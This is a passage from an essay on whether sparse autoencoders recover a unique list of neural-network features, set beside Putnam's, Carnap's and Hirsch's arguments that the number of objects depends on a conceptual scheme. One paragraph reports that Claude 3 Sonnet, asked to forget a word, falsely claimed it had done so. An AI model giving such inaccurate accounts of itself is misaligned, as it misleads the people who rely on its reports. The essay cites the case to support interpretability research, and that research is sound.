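Uniqueness is easier to test with dictionaries of the same size. A number called the seed sets the random weights that training starts from. If there is one right list for a given size and the method finds it, changing the seed should change only the order of the latents.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents across the two dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each.

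Only 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, 30% were shared. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia 160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contained roughly 100,000 latents that appeared only once, about three times the total number in a single dictionary.

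The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict quite accurately from this description where it fired. Its partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only that dictionary would have had no latent close to the one for country names.

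Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change can improve), so different starting points lead to different optima. Longer training made the dictionaries more alike, but adding latents made them less alike. The effect of adding latents is some evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries approach a single true list of features.

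However, agreement between dictionaries depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Most of these dictionaries came from TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the highest activations on each input. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. Leask and colleagues, who used an L1 penalty, found that 94% of latents had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size, although they compared only the decoder columns.

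Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed. For each latent in each dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder column within the 0.7 threshold of it. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

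| Comparison | Latents per dictionary | What counts as a match | Share of latents matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, L1 penalty (Leask and colleagues) | Several sizes | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | 94% |
| Pythia 160M, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | Same partner and cosine of at least 0.7 for both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | About 131,000 | As above | 30% |
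| GPT-2, TopK (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | Decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in 95% of other runs | 52% |
| GPT-2, L1 penalty (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | As above | 76–81% |

When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a group of stable latents, the reconstruction and the model's predictions got much worse. Switching off four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their lower activity, had little effect. The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, while more of the stable ones responded to phrases and broader meanings. Very few latents were stable when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability also depended on the network having learned something.

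So nearly all dictionaries may share a core of features, but the boundary of this core depends on the autoencoder. With an L1 penalty, fewer than 1% of latents were unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate than those of TopK dictionaries with a similar number of active latents. In TopK dictionaries, the unstable fraction levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

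Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of one dictionary together span much the same region of activation space as those of another, even though the individual directions differ. They reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Different dictionaries consistently recovered the 80 but divided the plane in different ways.

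In this example, the experimenters had made a definite list of 100 features, and the dictionaries still disagreed about 20 of them. Disagreement between seeds therefore shows that the method does not identify a unique list, but it does not show that no unique list exists. Gerasimov and colleagues add that the plane is one possible explanation for instability in real networks and may not account for every unstable latent. In GPT-2, the unstable latents share a region far larger than a plane, with an effective dimension around 60% of that of the whole space.

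### Autoencoders that look for different things

Two dictionaries can also differ because their autoencoders are built on different assumptions about what a feature looks like. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (*Projecting Assumptions*, 2025) worked out these assumptions from the rule that determines when a latent fires.

In an ordinary ReLU autoencoder, a latent fires only on activation vectors that lie on one side of a flat boundary. It can therefore fire on all examples of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The same is true of JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate cutoff for each latent.

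In TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how its score compares with the others, so the region where it fires can have a more complicated shape. Hindupur and colleagues show that this suits concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, which amounts to assuming that all concepts have the same number of dimensions. That is a problem if one concept varies along a single line and another in 30 independent ways.

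They tested both limitations on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. In the first test, some clusters lay close to the centre, where no flat boundary could isolate them. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above about 0.5 on an inner one. The second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when there were more active latents than the cluster had dimensions.

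Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that avoids both limitations. Its latents respond according to how close a vector is to learned points, and the number of active latents can vary. It identified the inner and outer clusters perfectly. On a vision model's activations for ten classes of image, it had the most selective latents overall, including perfectly selective ones for gas pumps and French horns.

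These results show that changing the architecture can change which concepts get a latent, even at the same dictionary size. They don't show that SpaDE's list is the correct one, because SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts and can split a single cluster into several parts if the experimenter makes it too sparse. The tests also cover only concepts that exclude one another, such as different image classes, while many features of a text can be present together.

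Hindupur and colleagues recommend designing autoencoders to match the way the network organizes its concepts. This is sensible when that organization is already partly known, but it is a somewhat circular way to discover how many features there are, because choosing the right autoencoder requires some of the knowledge it was supposed to provide. Dictionary methods also differ in more basic ways than the choice between ReLU and TopK. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that standard sparse autoencoders treat concepts as directions, while other dictionary methods treat them as points and build reconstructions by averaging between them.

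### The hope for a complete catalogue

The completeness of these lists matters for AI safety because some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and check each one. Paulo and Belrose trace this hope to Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition and to Olah's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the field's long-term goals. With a complete list, researchers might be able to establish, for example, that a model will never lie. A partial list can reveal a dangerous feature but can't rule out others.

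Anthropic researchers trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and tested their completeness using things that people can already list, such as the London boroughs. They gave the model a short prompt naming an item and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the explanation singled out the item. A latent explained as "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a Feynman latent, but one explained as "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would barely count.

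This is how the researchers found that many London boroughs had no latent, even in the largest dictionary. They thought they were probably missing most of the features, perhaps by orders of magnitude. They had no estimate of the total and were not sure that "all the features" was the right way to think about the problem.

The test can show that a dictionary has gaps, but we can't use it to count features, because the list of boroughs comes from the map of London, not from the network. The test also assumes that if the model can state a fact, it has a feature for that fact. But the model might not store the fact in a dedicated direction. A chess program that searches through many possible continuations can rank one move above another without a direction, or anything else, that represents the reason. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this kind of knowledge tacit. It exists in what the system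 as a whole is disposed to do, so a list of explicitly represented features would leave it out.

The plan to check every feature depends on what sceptics call the strong feature hypothesis. This is the claim that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction stands for a simple concept people can understand by itself. Plenty of evidence, including the experiments with the Arabic latent, supports the weaker claim that networks represent many concepts as directions. But finding many such directions is not strong evidence that networks compute with nothing else.

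One objection to the strong hypothesis is that concepts have no fixed order of simplicity. "Dog" might be a simple concept and "greyhound" a more complicated version of it, or "greyhound" might be simple and "dog" a compound of all the breeds. Neither the facts about dogs nor the meanings of the words seem to settle which is right. If there is no fact about which concepts are simple, then "one latent for each simple concept" doesn't determine a list of latents.

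I don't think this objection shows that a network has no definite set of features. The network might have a direction for "dog" that its later layers use, and no direction for "greyhound", even if neither concept is simpler in itself. The objection is strongest against the idea that the list of features comes from the world and the network learns it. Someone who defines features by what the network does can accept that neither concept is simpler, but would have to give up the assumption that every feature has a simple meaning. For example, a network might use a direction to count the steps in some internal procedure, and we could understand that direction only by understanding the procedure.

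Another objection is that a longer catalogue doesn't necessarily bring more understanding. In Jorge Luis Borges's story *Funes the Memorious*, a man with a perfect memory invents a number system in which every number has its own unrelated name. He can't see that this defeats the purpose of a number system, which is to build all numbers from a few parts. A dictionary that gives every coloured shape its own latent has a similar defect, because it adds detail but obscures colour and shape, the two properties that explain the pattern. A label also doesn't explain how the network works. A latent labelled "Arabic" might detect only the letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might also depend on grammar, and those would be very different mechanisms.

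The best defence of a dictionary is that it can be useful without being complete, because it can reveal features that researchers would not have thought to look for. In one test on Claude 3 Sonnet, the Anthropic researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. One of the latents active just before its answer was for internal conflict, which the researchers had not expected. When they increased that latent's activation, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it. This supports using a dictionary to search for worrying behaviour, but not to guarantee that there is none.

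### Choosing a size for a task

Leask and colleagues also defend sparse autoencoders as practical tools. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Their own tests support this. In one, they used single latents to predict known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a product review was positive. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not vary consistently with dictionary size. In another, they removed the latents most relevant to one concept and checked whether this affected only that concept. Larger dictionaries generally did worse, though not with every increase in size.

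The best dictionary size for a task is a matter of fact that experiments can settle, but it can differ from one task to the next. Choosing a size by task therefore gives a single number of features only if there is a reason to treat one task as more fundamental than the others. Leask and colleagues don't propose such a reason, and they suggest that researchers who want canonical units look for a different method.

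## Putnam's argument that the number of objects depends on a conceptual scheme

Two dictionaries of different sizes could both be correct and complete only if two correct lists of what exists can differ in length. Putnam argued that such lists can differ, using an imaginary world small enough for anyone to check the count. His argument grew out of the work of Rudolf Carnap, who thought that many philosophical disputes about what exists are really choices between languages.

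### Carnap's frameworks

In *Empiricism, semantics, and ontology*, first published in 1950, Carnap (1983) held that we need new expressions and rules for using them before we can talk about a new kind of thing. He called such a system a linguistic framework. The framework for natural numbers has numerals such as "five", the general word "number", words for properties and relations such as "odd" and "greater than", and variables for sentences of the form "there is an *n* such that ...".

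Questions we ask using a framework are internal to it. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is an internal question that we can answer by logic. "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" is internal to the framework of everyday things, and we can answer it by looking. Even "Are there numbers?" has an easy internal answer, because five is a number.

Philosophers who argue about whether numbers exist want to know more than this. They are asking whether the whole framework corresponds to reality, which Carnap called an external question. He thought it had no answer, because to be real in the scientific sense is to be an element of the framework, and that notion doesn't apply to the framework itself. He thought we could only ask the practical question of whether to use the framework. The efficiency of a language is a good reason to use it, but Carnap denied that it was evidence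 for the reality of the things the language describes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) illustrates this with two friends, Al and Bob. Both accept classes of objects, but Bob also accepts classes of classes of objects, which Al says don't exist. On Carnap's view, each is right in his own language, and they differ only in which language they prefer.

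Most philosophers came to side with W. V. Quine, who rejected Carnap's picture. Turner explains in *Metaontology* that Carnap needed a clear division between the rules that give words their meaning and the claims that we test by experience. Quine replied that surprising evidence can lead us to revise the rules too, without changing what we are talking about. On Quine's view, whether there are numbers is the same sort of question as whether there are electrons, and we answer both by looking for the best overall theory. Putnam's example challenges this view because it is hard to see what evidence could settle how many objects the example contains.

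### Three objects or seven

Putnam (1990), in *Realism with a Human Face*, recalls that Carnap often used miniature worlds when the two worked together on inductive logic in the early 1950s. One such world contains three individuals, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which have no parts in common. If "object" and "individual" apply to the same things, this world contains three objects.

Now suppose that a Polish logician describes the same world. Putnam is alluding to Stanisław Leśniewski, who invented mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes. In mereology, any two things have a sum, which is an object with both of them as parts. The Polish logician therefore counts seven objects:

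- the three individuals: x₁, x₂, x₃
- the three sums of two: x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₃
- the sum of all three: x₁ + x₂ + x₃

In general, *n* individuals of this kind give 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Each individual is either part of a given object or not, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, and we subtract the one that includes no individuals. The formula assumes that objects with the same parts are identical. Otherwise, adding x₃ to x₁ + x₂ might give a different object from adding x₁ to x₂ + x₃. Some logicians, though not Leśniewski, also accept a null object that is part of everything, and they would count eight objects for three individuals.

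This may look like Frege's pile of playing cards, which is one pack and 52 cards. But someone who counts packs doesn't deny that there are cards. Carnap and the Polish logician seem to contradict each other, because each claims to have counted everything. In logic, Carnap's claim is

∃x∃y∃z(x ≠ y & x ≠ z & y ≠ z & ∀w(w = x ∨ w = y ∨ w = z))

The formula for "there are exactly three objects" means that there are three different things and that everything is one of them. Unlike the formula for "exactly two Fs", it contains no concept F, such as "card" or "pack", that Carnap and the Polish logician could be using differently. Yet it is true in Carnap's description and false in the Polish logician's.

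Putnam draws a conclusion from this that we can set out in four steps:

1. Carnap's description and the Polish logician's description are both correct descriptions of the same world.
2. We can translate each description into the other without losing any facts.
3. Nothing in the world favours one use of "object" and "exist" over the other.
4. Therefore, "How many objects are there?" has an answer once we have chosen a use of these words, but it has no answer independently of such a choice.

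The conclusion doesn't make the answer arbitrary. Once we have chosen Carnap's language, we have to say that there are three objects, because that is how many there are. In *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), Putnam says there are "external facts", but he thinks it makes no sense to ask what they are "independent of all conceptual choices" (quoted in Raatikainen, *Putnam, Languages and Worlds*, 2001).

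### How the translation works

Putnam gives an example in which x₁ is entirely red and x₂ is entirely black. The Polish logician can truly say:

(1) There is an object which is partly red and partly black.

In Carnap's language this seems false, since none of the three individuals has two colours. But Carnap can say:

(2) There is an object which is red and an object which is black.

Whenever (1) is true in the Polish logician's language, (2) is true in Carnap's, because a sum is partly red only if it has a red individual as a part, and partly black only if it has a black one. Conversely, if there is a red individual and a black individual, their sum is partly red and partly black.

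The same approach works for other sentences. Wherever the Polish logician speaks of an object, Carnap can speak of one or more individuals taken together. The Polish logician can in turn translate Carnap's "object" as "object with no smaller parts".

| Original sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| Polish logician: "x₁ is part of x₁ + x₂." | Carnap: "x₁ is one of x₁ and x₂." |
| Polish logician: "There are seven objects." | Carnap: "There are seven ways to choose one or more individuals." |
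| Carnap: "There are three objects." | Polish logician: "There are three objects with no smaller parts." |
| Carnap: "No object is both red and black." | Polish logician: "No object with no smaller parts is both red and black." |

In a finite world, Carnap can write out the seven cases separately, so he doesn't have to replace four suspicious sums with seven "ways to choose" that might be equally suspicious.

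The translation works on whole sentences. It doesn't identify the sum x₁ + x₂ with anything in Carnap's language, and the phrase "object which is partly red and partly black" has no translation by itself. So the translation doesn't show whether (1) and (2) have the same meaning. Putnam lists seven views of how they are related, including that they are logically equivalent, that they agree in truth but differ in meaning, and that (1) is a useful fiction. He thinks there is no fact of the matter about which view is correct.

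This answer is partly a response to Donald Davidson, who held that if we understand a foreign sentence, we must be able to say in our own language what would make it true. That statement must also be a reasonable translation by ordinary standards, and (2) isn't a reasonable translation of (1). If Carnap's language is our own and contains no better translation, we would have to conclude that the Polish logician's language is meaningless. Putnam attributes this conclusion to the assumption that an interpreter has only one language of their own. We can learn both ways of speaking, as anyone who has followed the example has done.

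Marvan (2016) reports in *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* that Putnam also rejected the simpler explanation that "object" has two meanings, so Carnap and the Polish logician don't disagree. Putnam thought they use the word differently, but not so differently that a dictionary would need two entries. He compared it with "There is too much coffee on the table", which we could say about full mugs, a spill or bags of beans. The word "coffee" keeps its core meaning but applies to somewhat different things each time.

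The comparison is limited because we can describe the mugs, the spill and the bags in a single vocabulary and say exactly what each speaker had in mind, while Putnam denies that there is such a neutral vocabulary for "object". But he needs something stronger than a difference in meaning, because nobody doubts that people could use the word "object" differently. Carnap's view faces a similar problem. According to Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, Matti Eklund thinks that a Carnapian framework is just a natural language such as English, a reading Broughton disputes. If Eklund is right, saying that an answer depends on the framework might only mean that it depends on what our words mean.

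### One dough and many cutters

A natural reply to Putnam is that there is one world, which we can cut up in different ways, like dough. On this view, Carnap's way of cutting gives three objects and the Polish logician's gives seven, but the dough itself doesn't depend on how we cut it.

Putnam responds by asking what the parts of the dough are. If they are all seven objects, we have the Polish logician's description, and if they are only the three individuals, we have Carnap's. The dough was supposed to be something both sides could accept before any cutting, but saying what its parts are already means adopting one side's description.

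Putnam defines conceptual relativity as the view that every truth has an aspect of fact and an aspect of convention, but that it is a mistake to divide a truth into a factual part and a conventional part. The dough metaphor makes this division, with the dough as the factual part and the cutting as the conventional part.

Putnam also gives a more traditional example, the points in a geometrical plane. Leibniz thought points were parts of the plane, and Kant thought they were mere limits. On Kant's view, we can replace a point with something abstract, such as a set of spheres that shrink towards it. If both views are acceptable, even whether a point is a concrete part of space or an abstract object depends on the description. Putnam writes that if God agreed to say whether points really exist, he would answer "I don't know", because there is a limit to how far questions make sense.

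Putnam's reply to the dough metaphor works against someone who claims to have a neutral list of objects. But a realist could accept the Polish logician's list instead, and say that all seven objects exist and that Carnap has left out four of them, as we leave out the air when we say that a box is empty. Putnam points out that this description is the Polish logician's, but that doesn't show that it is false. Turner describes an extreme version of this realist view, maximalism, on which every possible concept applies to something.

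### Relativity and pluralism

Putnam came to distinguish conceptual relativity from conceptual pluralism, in which very different vocabularies describe the same part of the world and neither is reducible to the other. For example, we can describe a room in terms of tables and chairs or in terms of particles. Physics and literary criticism are an extreme case, since we can't even imagine how to translate one into the other. Marvan sets out this distinction, drawing largely on Putnam's *Ethics without Ontology* (2004).

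In a case of pluralism, we can accept both descriptions at once. There is a table in the room, and there are also particles in the room, although we can't translate either description into the other. In a case of conceptual relativity, we can't combine the two descriptions, at least on the face of it, because "There are exactly three objects and exactly seven objects" is a contradiction. We can, however, translate each into the other.

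Putnam's earlier writing distinguished less clearly between conceptual relativity and merely having two useful descriptions of something. "Truth and Convention", the chapter of *Realism with a Human Face* that contains the three-object example, opens with the scheme of everyday objects and the scheme of particles and their sums. Putnam denies that either is the one that is "really true". The later distinction makes his thesis narrower and easier to test. Two useful descriptions of something are a case of conceptual relativity only if they can be translated into each other and seem to conflict.

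### Is one side simply wrong?

Putnam states the most obvious objection through an invented critic, Professor Antipode. The professor understands what it means to call a car, a bee or even a nose an object, but he thinks it is crazy to say that his nose and the Eiffel Tower together make up an object. He says we can't create objects by postulating them, any more than we can bake a cake that way. On his view, Carnap, not the Polish logician, counts the objects correctly.

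Peter van Inwagen makes a similar objection in earnest. Marvan reports that van Inwagen thinks stipulating that sums exist is like stipulating that there is a golden mountain, and that he denies that a cat and a dog have a sum. Van Inwagen also finds Putnam's argument unintelligible. It is easy to see why someone might think so. If Putnam's description of a world with three individuals leaves open whether they have sums, he hasn't yet told us how many objects there are. If it rules out sums, the Polish logician has misdescribed the world. In either case, he hasn't described one fully specified world with two correct counts.

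That dilemma assumes that "Are there sums?" has a single meaning that we understand before choosing between the descriptions, and Putnam denies this. In the preface to *Realism with a Human Face*, he says of similar disputes, such as whether numbers really exist, that we can't imagine how any creature could find out the answer. He challenges any philosopher who has a method of "metaphysical verification" to show that it works. Professor Antipode has trouble meeting this challenge, because he has offered little more than his conviction that sums are absurd. But the fact that we can't find out whether something exists doesn't by itself show that there is no fact about it.

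Professor Antipode also has a better argument, which Putnam takes from Quine. He can argue that we have no reason to believe in sums if we can say everything we need to say without mentioning them. Similarly, Frege and Bertrand Russell showed how to replace talk of numbers with talk of sets, and Quine concluded that we have no reason to believe in numbers in addition to sets. On this view, we could keep talking like the Polish logician for convenience while regarding such talk as make-believe.

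Putnam notes that this kind of argument is indecisive if each side can eliminate the other's objects, but here only Carnap seems able to do so. He can do without sums, while the Polish logician needs the individuals, because they are three of the seven objects. A preference for fewer objects would therefore favour Carnap. Putnam agrees with the historical Carnap that this is a reason to choose a language for some purposes but isn't evidence about what exists. That leaves a disagreement about whether simplicity is ever evidence for what exists, which the example of a world with three individuals can't settle.

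Other critics point to differences between sums and ordinary things. Marvan discusses Putnam's example of a lamp, in which *a* is the body and bulb and *b* is the detachable shade. If *a* and *a* + *b* are both lamps, the Polish logician has to say there are two lamps in the room, which is false. But this isn't a serious problem, because "lamp" is a sortal, and someone who accepts all three objects can still count only one of them as a lamp. Barry Smith raises a stronger objection, that sums like that of the nose and the Eiffel Tower have no place in scientific laws, whereas ordinary objects do. This is at least a reason to doubt that the two descriptions are equally good for science.

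### Languages, theories and translations

Raatikainen argues that Putnam has confused languages with theories. To get the language of mereology, we only need to add a phrase for "is part of" to Carnap's language. This doesn't commit us to any sums. Professor Antipode can use exactly the same language to say that x₁ and x₂ have no sum. To get seven objects, we have to accept an axiom:

For every x and every y, there is an object z such that z = x + y.

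Likewise, adding the symbol for "is a member of" to a language doesn't guarantee that there are infinite sets, which requires the axioms of set theory. The Polish logician and Professor Antipode therefore share a language but disagree about whether a claim in it is true.

This is a good objection to Putnam's view when he describes it as a choice of language, as he often does. It is less effective against Carnap, whose frameworks include rules as well as vocabulary. His rules for numbers already guarantee that there are numbers. Putnam could likewise treat the axiom as part of what determines how the Polish logician uses "there is". Raatikainen anticipates a related reply, that there is no sharp line between a language and a theory, and answers that the line is perfectly clear for formal languages like these. That is true, but we can't tell from formal logic whether someone who accepts the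 axiom has discovered something or adopted a way of speaking. Putnam's best reason for calling it a way of speaking is that, given the translation, accepting the axiom seems to make no difference to anything else we say about the world.

Much depends on the translation, and Eklund has criticised this part of the view. In *Putnam on Ontology*, he finds some important truth in what Putnam says but is largely critical of conceptual relativity. In discussing Eli Hirsch's later development of the idea, Turner describes two objections that Eklund and John Hawthorne have raised to translations of this kind.

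Two sentences can be true in exactly the same circumstances without expressing the same thought. "There is a table here" and "There are particles arranged like a table here" may always be true together, but someone could believe one and doubt the other. The same goes for (1) and (2). If the translation preserves only truth, it doesn't show that Carnap and the Polish logician are saying the same thing in different words.

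The other objection is that the translation can fail when one side talks about what the other says. Suppose the Polish logician says, "When Professor Antipode says that there is an object which is partly red and partly black, he speaks truly, because there is such an object." In Professor Antipode's language, this becomes "When I say that there is an object which is partly red and partly black, I speak truly, because there is a red object and a black object." Professor Antipode will reject this because he thinks he would be speaking falsely, so the translation has turned a statement the Polish logician accepts into one Professor Antipode denies.

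Turner points out that this doesn't rule out a good translation, since one of the two may be wrong about the other's language. But it weakens the claim that we can regard both as entirely right. We might try to limit the translation to sentences about the three individuals and leave out sentences about language. Putnam goes further and says that conceptual relativity reappears when we discuss what the two sides mean, so there may be more than one correct account of their meanings too. This is consistent, but it makes his position harder to evaluate, because anyone who doubts that the translation is adequate will be told that this also depends on the choice of scheme.

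### Matter with no smallest parts

The translation also works only if every object consists of individuals with no smaller parts, a condition that is easy to miss in a world with three individuals. Turner discusses a world that fails this condition because its matter is what philosophers call "gunk", in which every part has smaller parts.

The Polish logician can describe a world of gunk, in which every object, perhaps including tables, has smaller parts. But Carnap translates "there is an object" as "there are one or more individuals", where individuals have no smaller parts. A world of gunk has no individuals, so every such translation is false, including the translation of a true sentence about a table into one about particles. The formula 2ⁿ − 1 doesn't help either, because there is no *n* to put into it.

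If Carnap chooses larger pieces of matter as his individuals, his language still leaves out parts that the Polish logician recognises. Dividing the matter into two pieces lets him translate talk of three objects, four pieces let him translate talk of 15, and eight let him translate talk of 255. But every piece has further parts, however finely he divides the matter. He could accept all the parts as individuals, but they overlap, so he would give up the simple list that made his description different from the Polish logician's.

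Putnam claimed only that this translation was easy to give for languages with finitely many individuals, so gunk (matter with no smallest parts) isn't a counterexample to his original case. But it is a problem for extending his argument to the real world. The equivalence of the two ways of speaking would then depend on whether matter has smallest parts, which is presumably a fact about matter rather than a choice of language.

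### Conceptual relativity without giving up realism

Putnam first presented the argument as part of what he called internal realism. On this view, truth was roughly what we could justify believing under good enough conditions, and objects depended on our schemes of description. Marvan explains that Putnam later gave up both ideas, accepting that we may be unable to verify some truths and that the world is as it is independently of us. But he continued to defend conceptual relativity, because he still rejected the idea that reality has only one correct and complete description.

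In his last writings on the subject, Putnam preferred an example from physics. Bosons and fermions are very different kinds of particle. For example, any number of bosons can be in the same quantum state, but two fermions can't. Yet in certain numbers of spacetime dimensions, physicists can reformulate some models built from fermions as equivalent models built only from bosons. Putnam concluded that the bosons and fermions in such a system are "artifacts of the representation used", and that what is real is the quantum system both models describe.

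Marvan thinks this is a better example than mereology. The Polish logician's language is an optional extension of a more basic one, but neither bosons nor fermions are optional in this way. Both also have a place in scientific laws, so the objections from van Inwagen and Smith don't apply. But "boson" and "fermion" are two words with different meanings, so this example lacks the apparent contradiction between two uses of one word that made the case of three or seven objects so striking.

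He concludes that conceptual relativity is compatible with realism, because we choose only how to describe what exists. There may even be one true description of the world, as long as parts of it can be correctly formulated in more than one way. Carnap's description doesn't mention sums, but it expresses the same facts as a description that does.

That makes the thesis much less alarming, but it still matters for counting. If two equivalent descriptions of a system list different objects, a realist of this kind can say that the system is real but the number of objects depends on the description. We can't infer this from the translation alone. Marvan notes that two theories can be formally translatable into each other even if one is about genetics and the other about numbers, so we also need a reason to think that both describe the same thing. We know that they do in the world of three individuals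 because Putnam set up the example that way. Marvan admits that he doesn't know how to show it for bosons and fermions.

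## Quantifier variance and the objections to it

Eli Hirsch, who credits Putnam with the basic idea, turned it into a thesis about possible languages and named it quantifier variance. Quantifiers are expressions such as "there is", "something" and "every". Hirsch and Warren's two central claims in *Quantifier Variance* (2019) are that languages can differ in what their speakers mean by "there is", and that some of these languages are equally good for describing reality. Some of Hirsch's main opponents accept the first claim but reject the second.

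### Modest and strong variance

If "there is" can differ in meaning from one language to another, we need some way of recognising it in each. Hirsch and Warren use its inferential role, which consists mainly of two rules:

- **Introduction:** from "*a* is F", infer "there is an F".
- **Elimination:** if a conclusion that doesn't mention *a* follows from "*a* is F", and we have assumed nothing else about *a*, then it also follows from "there is an F".

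For example, if "*a* is a burglar" implies that a window was open, whoever *a* is, then "there is a burglar" implies it too.

Hirsch and Warren also think that meaning comes from use. An interpreter should assign truth conditions to the sentences of a language so that what its speakers say on reflection comes out true as far as possible, a principle philosophers call charity. A sentence's truth condition is the set of possible situations in which it is true. A word's meaning is whatever it contributes to the truth conditions of whole sentences.

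Two imaginary communities speak different languages, N and U. The speakers of N talk like mereological nihilists, philosophers who think that only "simples", things without parts, exist. They deny that there are chairs but say that there are simples arranged chairwise. The speakers of U talk like universalists, who think that any things at all have a sum. They say that there are chairs, and that there is an object made up of someone's nose and the Eiffel Tower. Both communities follow the two rules. But if we translated "there is" in one language as "there is" in the other, we would have to say that one community is wrong about nearly everything it says about chairs, trees and people. Charity is therefore a reason to give the two expressions different meanings. Modest variance is the claim that many languages are related in this way.

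Strong variance adds the claim that equivalent languages are equally good metaphysically, though one may be more convenient. Two languages are equivalent if every sentence of each has the same truth condition as some sentence of the other. A language could still be special if its speakers could use it to express truth conditions that can't be expressed in any other language.

Strong variance supports treating two lists of different lengths as equally correct only if their languages can express the same facts. Even then, not every count varies between the languages. In Putnam's miniature world, speakers of N and U give different numbers of objects, but they agree that there are three simples.

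### When a dispute is merely verbal

Suppose a nihilist and a universalist argue about whether there are chairs. By Hirsch's test, their dispute is merely verbal if each can charitably interpret the other as speaking truly in the other's own language. The nihilist can say that in U, "there are chairs" is true whenever there are simples arranged chairwise. The universalist can say that in N, the same sentence is true only if some simple is a chair, which is never the case. On the strong view, an argument about which language is better would also lack substance, because Hirsch and Warren consider N and U equivalent.

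This reading applies only to people who have departed from ordinary usage and don't defer to other speakers. In ordinary English, "there are trout" and "there are turkeys" are true, but "there are trout-turkeys" (objects made up of a trout and a turkey) is false. Hirsch denies in English that there are scattered sums, which is consistent with his view that universalists speak truly in U but would speak falsely in English.

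Hirsch and Warren's criterion is whether two languages can express the same truth conditions, not whether anyone can find out which sentences are true. A question can therefore be unanswerable without being verbal. Historians may never learn how many people sailed on a ship whose records are lost, but if one says 40 and another says 50, and they use these words in the same way, at most one is right.

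Much therefore depends on translation. Sider (2009) criticizes variance in *Ontological Realism*, where he describes a general method a nihilist could use to translate the universalist's sentences. "Some book rests on some table" becomes "there are some simples arranged tablewise and some simples arranged bookwise, and the second simples are on the first". "Some computers communicate only with one another" is harder to translate. The method already replaces each computer with several simples, so the nihilist needs a further kind of quantifier for several groups of simples.

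Sider calls these translations "hostile" because both disputants would reject them. If two people are arguing about whether geese live by the bank, distinguishing "river bank" from "financial bank" will end the argument, but the nihilist and the universalist will carry on arguing even after we offer them the translations. Sider admits that this doesn't refute Hirsch, since people can talk past each other without noticing.

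Rossberg's draft paper *On the Logic of Quantifier Variance* (2008) points out a problem with claims about what is possible. Someone who rejects sums can say there might have been exactly two objects. A universalist has to call this impossible, because two simples have a sum, which is a third object. Here we can translate "exactly two objects" as "exactly two simples". But Rossberg sees no guarantee that we can always translate possible claims as possible ones and impossible claims as impossible ones. If we can't, the languages aren't equivalent, and strong variance doesn't apply to them.

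### A mind-independent world

Hirsch presents variance as a form of realism, on which the world determines whether a sentence's truth conditions hold, even though speakers determine what those conditions are. People invented the concept of a planet without inventing planets. Similarly, if a community switched from N to U, its members would start saying "there are chairs", but nothing would happen to the simples. They could also say truly in U that the chairs would still exist if everyone stopped talking about them.

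Hirsch agrees with Putnam that there is no point in looking for facts that are already structured like a particular language. In a passage that Rossberg quotes, Hirsch describes people using different concepts of existence to express "the same (unstructured) facts". Putnam denied that "object" simply has two meanings, but Hirsch holds that the quantifiers do differ in meaning, though the sentences that use them can have the same truth conditions.

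Hirsch has a partial answer to the objection that a translation can preserve truth without preserving the thought. Hirsch and Warren admit that when a speaker of U sees a brown dog and a green turtle and says that something is partly brown and partly green, English may have no sentence that expresses exactly what the speaker believes. They don't consider this a major problem, because their notion of equivalence requires only the same truth conditions. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare languages as tools for describing the world, but the translation doesn't preserve everything we would ordinarily call meaning.

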